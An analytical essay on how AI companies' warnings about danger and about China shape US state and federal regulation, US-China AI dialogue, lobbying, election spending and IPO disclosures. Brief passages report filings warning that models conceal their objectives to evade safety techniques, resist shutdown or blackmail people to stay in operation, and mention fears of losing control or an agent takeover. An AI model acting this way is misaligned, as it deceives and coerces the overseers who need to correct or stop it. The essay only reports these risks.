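The companies disagreed about SB 1047. Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic criticized an early version, but after amendments told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mostly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used for anything risky.

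SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves out most of what the companies had feared in SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European ones.

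California's law therefore deals mainly with the risks the companies describe, rather than competition with China, and its requirements are close to what the companies were already doing. That makes the law easy to defend and limits how much it changes.

### From a ban on state laws to the White House accord

In Washington, the companies' statements about China had more influence than their statements about catastrophic risk. In March 2025, OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that supporters warned of losing the AI arms race to China without this moratorium.

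On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban. Amodei had argued in the New York Times that it was too blunt, but his warnings about dangerous models were probably not decisive, and neither were concerns about China. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove it, was mainly worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy.

The administration then pursued the same aim without Congress. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, told agencies to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules. That December, Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that American companies could win only if they were free to innovate. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a judge or Congress to block one.

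The plan also included some of the companies' warnings about danger. It called for the government to test frontier models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and to support research on understanding and controlling AI. Most of this fits the national security framing that Anthropic had chosen for severe risk in its own submission. That framing may have helped get its requests into the plan.

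Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the general idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the race. The paper quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" as an example. Abiri does not ask whether the race is real. The paper accepts that it is, and tests whether deregulation would help to win it, which depends on three assumptions:

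- **A durable lead.** Deregulation has to give a country an advantage that lasts. Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- **A real cost.** Safety rules have to slow companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, as environmental rules did for electric cars.
- **A net gain in security.** The extra speed has to be worth more than the risks it brings. Abiri replies that deregulation would make it easier to spread propaganda, then to build biological weapons, and finally to lose control of AI.

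The three time horizons in the last answer come from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. So Abiri uses one company's warnings to answer another company's argument about China, although Anthropic's publications contain both.

This is a legal argument supported by selected examples. It does not measure how often politicians use the idea or how much of a burden a given rule imposes. If a lead disappears within months, then, as Abiri says, it is not worth permanently giving up safety rules to gain a few months. But with so short a lead, a slowdown of a few months could erase all of it, which is what Johnson and Trump say they fear. The percentages also make America's lead look smaller than it was in December 2026, when Chinese models still trailed by about six months.

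Johnson said in September 2026 that companies could regulate themselves, and two weeks later the White House adopted a similar approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

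The administration had called the essay's supporters conspirators, but it then adopted a version of Amodei's first step, the only one that doesn't require any company to slow down. Its version left out the limits on pace and any demand for a law.

### Warnings as arguments for a ban

Some politicians on the left drew stronger conclusions from the companies' warnings than the company leaders did. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by proposing a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, which suggests that he accepts Amodei's warnings but finds his remedy too weak.

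On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it and asked how many more warnings Congress needed. She wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and wrote that this "can’t wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

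Wang had asked researchers to leave the "default path" and build AI that gives people more autonomy, but he had not asked for a ban. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Supporters of racing and of a ban can therefore both quote him if they omit the dates of his statements.

Ansari could fairly answer that an expert who is right about a danger may still recommend the wrong remedy. The quotation supports her claim that people inside the industry are worried, but she has to defend the ban with other arguments. Similarly, Cruz could use Altman's "disastrous" as evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but he needed more than that to show that advance approval would lose the race.

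### Beijing's answers and the new dialogue

Chinese officials responded mostly to Amodei's remarks about China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. A senior security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder others, KPBS reported. Guo's reply doesn't address Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, though that would be as bad for China as for anyone.

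At the same time, the Commerce Ministry was defending Chinese companies, saying that the American agencies' claims about distillation were groundless, that many AI companies used the technique, and that Washington wanted a monopoly. American labs had been making the accusation for well over a year. In December 2025, Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese labs "freeload" on American ones. The accusation began as a company's complaint about its rivals, and it became much harder for Beijing to ignore once three government agencies made it.

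The Global Times presented open-weight models as China's alternative to American control. In an investigation, it reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share. That is a fair point about access, but it doesn't address the worry that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

Officials were more cooperative in private. Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI alongside trade before the two presidents met, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 15 September, Garekar wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Ten days later, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US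 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two countries had held a first AI dialogue in 2024, according to NDTV, so the idea predates Amodei's essay.

The White House called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The American name is misleading outside Washington because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. China's agreement to the dialogue is therefore not evidence that it has joined a race to build AI that outperforms everyone.

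In November, Bessent said the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement included the agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement, in writing, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

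By late November, the two governments had begun preparing a channel, planned to compare tests and reached an unwritten understanding, which they described differently. Neither Bessent's speech nor the accounts of Shenzhen mention a formal session. Bessent also said that America would go on restricting advanced chips, so the two governments are talking about safety while competing over hardware. Amodei had asked for roughly this combination in his third step, but with a slower pace.

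### What mentioning China does to public opinion

Politicians on both sides claim to speak for the public. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question didn't mention China, so Trump could reply that people would answer differently if they knew China might benefit from the delay.

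To test that, a pollster would have to put the same question to two randomly chosen groups and mention China to only one. Suppose that 70 per cent of the group that did not hear about China supported slower development, and 55 per cent of the group that did. The mention would then have lowered support by about 15 points. With 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six points could easily be due to chance.

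Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, came fairly close to this in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read an article urging America to stay ahead of China in AI, one on the dangers of an arms race, one about using AI for the good of all humanity, or no article. Everyone then said how much they agreed that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

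People tended to agree with both statements, though the researchers had expected them to choose one. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation more than investment. But all the participants, including those who read no article, had first been told that an arms race between America and China was beginning. The experiment therefore compares different arguments about China, but cannot measure the effect of mentioning China. It also predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about military AI.

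Comparing separate polls doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in date, sample and wording as well as in whether they name China. Neither survey gives politicians sound evidence that Americans would accept more risk from AI in order to beat China, or that they would refuse to. But the 2018 result suggests that many people want both safety and a lead, as Amodei does.

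## Whether the companies' conduct and interests fit their words

People who want safety and a lead over China hear about both mainly from companies that make money from AI. Critics suspect that these companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise it, ask for safety rules to shut out smaller rivals, and talk about China to prevent regulation or win subsidies and contracts.

Critics who call the warnings advertising argue that a product that might end the world sounds worth paying for, and that the company warning about it sounds responsible. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thinks the warnings were aimed at investors. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he argued that Amodei's proposal suited Anthropic's share sale because the company could present slower revenue growth as responsibility. The critics' case would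 be stronger if companies warned more forcefully whenever they had something to sell, and it is weaker for warnings that reduced sales or came before the product. Altman, for example, wrote about the threat from superhuman AI in a 2015 blog post, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI.

The charge about rivals is usually called *regulatory capture*, which means that an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. David Sacks and Yann LeCun have both accused Anthropic of it. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude, LeCun told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought these people wanted governments to regulate open models out of existence. A rule that Anthropic already meets and a start-up can't afford would support the charge, while a rule that exempts start-ups would count against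 it.

Critics in both the United States and China accuse the companies of self-interest when they talk about China. American critics say the companies bring up China whenever somebody proposes a rule. Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher in Beijing, told Global Times that the Americans' safety demands were really about preserving their advantage. A good test of a company's sincerity is whether it also supports policies on China that cost it money.

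### The dispute between Sacks and Clark

On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

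Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei also rejected the charge and stressed that he agreed with Vice President Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

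The argument centred on California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to shut out start-ups. It could still favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion over the year to September 2026, but 1.7 per cent of the revenue of a rival that earns $600 million.

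Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, so his argument warrants the same scrutiny as Amodei's. He is a venture capitalist, and the kind of start-ups he invests in would benefit from fewer rules.

Dave Karpf makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply for one.

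This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, but it concerns weak oversight of Anthropic rather than unfair treatment of its rivals. Amodei's November request for a law partly addresses it, because a law could make a public agency pay the evaluators and could bar them from working for a lab for some years afterwards.

### What each company has to gain

Nvidia's position on China follows from its business, since it sells chips and wants to sell them there. Microsoft rents out computing power and wanted the US government to let more countries buy chips freely. In November 2025, it backed a bill that would have made Nvidia serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The bill would have helped Microsoft get chips for its data centres.

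Anthropic also backed that bill, and it has more to lose from Chinese models than most AI companies because it earns nearly all its revenue from selling access to its own models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, although Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending. Controls on chips and distillation would weaken the companies that make these cheaper models.

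Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by its commercial interests. Its campaign for chip controls antagonizes Nvidia, which supplies many of the chips it uses. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 per cent. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI in China, thought the ban's immediate effect might be modest because many of these customers were already choosing Chinese models.

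OpenAI's requests on China are easier to explain. It asked for a global ban on Huawei's chips, freedom to train on copyrighted work and preemption of state laws, all of which would help it commercially. OpenAI has made sacrifices for safety, such as delaying releases, but it's hard to find a China policy it supports that would do its business much harm.

Google sells cloud services and designs its own AI chips, so its request for lighter export rules on cloud companies fits its business. It also profits from its competitor Anthropic, in which it held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud.

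Meta cites competition with China to defend open models, which help its products spread and prevent rivals from charging for something similar. But it has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the Chinese government, because companies in China that advertise to foreigners provided about 11 per cent of its revenue in 2024. Meta has mostly asked for freedom to publish its own models rather than for measures against China, so it can use the argument without much risk to that income.

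Elon Musk has interests on several sides. xAI sells to the Pentagon, while Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, which may help explain why he talks about China's electricity more than its government. When Musk wrote that "Dario is right" about slowing down, he was agreeing with the head of a customer, Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Anthropic rents computing power from Musk and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times. SpaceX's whole AI division had revenue of $818 million and lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*, so Anthropic's quarterly payments would be more than ten times the division's revenue in that quarter.

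### Lobbying and election money

Companies have to disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Anthropic had spent about $700,000 in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so Meta's includes child safety and privacy as well as AI.

The election money is larger. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, runs a network of *super PACs*, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, although its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million. Marc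 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave $12.5 million each.

Amodei gave $1 million to the rival network, Public First, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Meta has its own committees and planned to spend about $65 million in 2026, mostly on state politics.

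Together, Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI and who lost in June.

Leading the Future promised from the start to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI, and its leaders said Bores's bill would harm American competitiveness and national security. But one of its best-known advertisements against him attacked his former job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration officers. The network evidently thought Manhattan voters would care more about immigration than about a race with China.

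Public First Action uses China to argue for restrictions. It campaigns for chip export controls as well as safety rules, and in early 2026 it ran advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Both networks therefore claim to protect the American lead, Public First Action by limiting what China can buy and the other by removing rules for American companies.

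By autumn, supporting AI politically had become awkward. Brockman and his wife withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million because the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI employees who wanted stricter regulation had criticized the couple, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*.

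The AI super PAC Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

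Brockman's gift is some of the best evidence for the suspicion that companies use talk of China to prevent regulation. Bores's law requires large developers to publish safety plans, which OpenAI had already promised in Seoul to do. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he is the company's president, and in November 2026 he and Altman called for shared safety limits.

### What the companies tell investors

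OpenAI is still private and has not published a share-offering document, but Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, both filed one in 2026.

Investors who sue over a falsehood or omission in such a document don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, so a company's admissions about the present are informative. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

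The same liability also makes companies cautious, so they list many dangers. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* notes that a company does not necessarily expect every outcome it lists. Lawyers remove bold forecasts and promises the company might not keep. Musk called data centres in space "a no-brainer", but SpaceX told investors they might never be commercially viable, according to CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*.

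The AI risks these two reports found in SpaceX's document concern the company's technology and investigations into sexual images made with Grok, while Musk's warnings about AI have mostly been about human extinction.

Anthropic warned investors that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz noted that it played down the danger to humanity. This is evidence against Zhang's theory, because if Anthropic thought fear attracted investors, it would have had every reason to emphasize that danger when selling shares.

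Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety. A bank may well pay more for a model from a cautious company, so safety can be a selling point even if the risk of extinction isn't.

The document also shows that Anthropic has strong reasons to move quickly. Mowshowitz read it as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak, so a 90-day delay would use up half of a model's best-selling period.

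Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, The Tech Portal reported. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, which is twice its revenue over the year to September, although it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so new shareholders can't force the company to go faster, and racing would be the founders' choice. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders also sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering. Those shares were worth about $2 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

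Amodei's essays present a Chinese lead as a danger to democracy, while Anthropic's share-offering document, which has to cover risks to investors, presents China mostly as a danger to revenue. In it, Anthropic warns that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*), and that Chinese rivals could copy Claude and sell the result more cheaply. Anthropic also told investors that tighter Western regulation could help competitors in countries with fewer rules. OpenAI had used almost the same argument against state laws, but Amodei is still asking for tighter regulation.

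Anthropic has also been subject to export controls itself. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the company suspended all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. If a company's warnings are only advertising, they have a serious drawback, because telling the government that its products are dangerous gives officials a reason to stop it from selling them.

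### Acts that cost something

A sacrifice is better evidence of belief than a statement because a company that doesn't believe its own warnings is less likely to give something up for them. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincere. If 95 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of insincere ones would publish a worried essay, reading one from the company raises the reader's estimate only to 54 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere companies but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would give up a large contract over the same worry, seeing the company do so raises the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent.

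The table gives each company one act that fits its words and one that doesn't, so it can't show which company is the most honest.

| Company | Statement | Later act | Cost to the company | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026: the industry needs to pace development | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales, amount unknown | Good |
| OpenAI | May 2023: supports licences for powerful models | August 2024: opposes California's SB 1047 | None | Poor, though it wanted federal rules |
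| Anthropic | January 2025: keep powerful AI from China's military | September 2025: bans Chinese-owned customers | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Good |
| Anthropic | October 2024: democracies must keep the upper hand in AI | September 2025: takes investment from Qatar's state fund | None, it gained capital | Poor |
| Google | June 2018: no AI for weapons | October 2018: stops bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract | A chance at up to $10 billion | Good at the time |
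| Google | September 2026: Hassabis supports pacing | Releases four frontier models by 18 November | None | Poor |
| Meta | July 2025: will be careful about which models it opens | 2026: delays a Muse model over safety and security | Lost time, amount unknown | Good, if that was the reason |
| Meta | March 2025: America needs open models to compete with China | Early 2026: keeps its new flagship model closed | None | Poor |
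| xAI | March 2024: Musk says AI might end humanity | August 2024: Musk supports SB 1047 | Legal duties, if the governor had signed it | Good |
| xAI | March 2023: Musk signs a call for a six-month pause | July 2023: launches xAI | None, he gained a company | Poor |

Some of the costs may be smaller than they look. Google also lacked some of the security certifications it needed for the Pentagon contract, so it might not have won. Anthropic lost government work when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. That would have been a commercial reason to refuse if Anthropic had expected it, but it probably didn't, since the government was also threatening to cut it off from military contractors.

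The investment from Qatar is awkward for Anthropic because Qatar is a monarchy without competitive national elections. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a leaked message that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He is probably right, but taking such investment makes it harder to present Anthropic's choices as a defence of democracy.

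An executive can be sincere and still be wrong. Amodei may sincerely believe that a lead over China will leave time for safety work, but whether it does depends on how much time that work needs and whether anyone uses the lead to do it. Nvidia would make billions of dollars from selling chips to China, but its claim that export controls strengthen Huawei could still be true.
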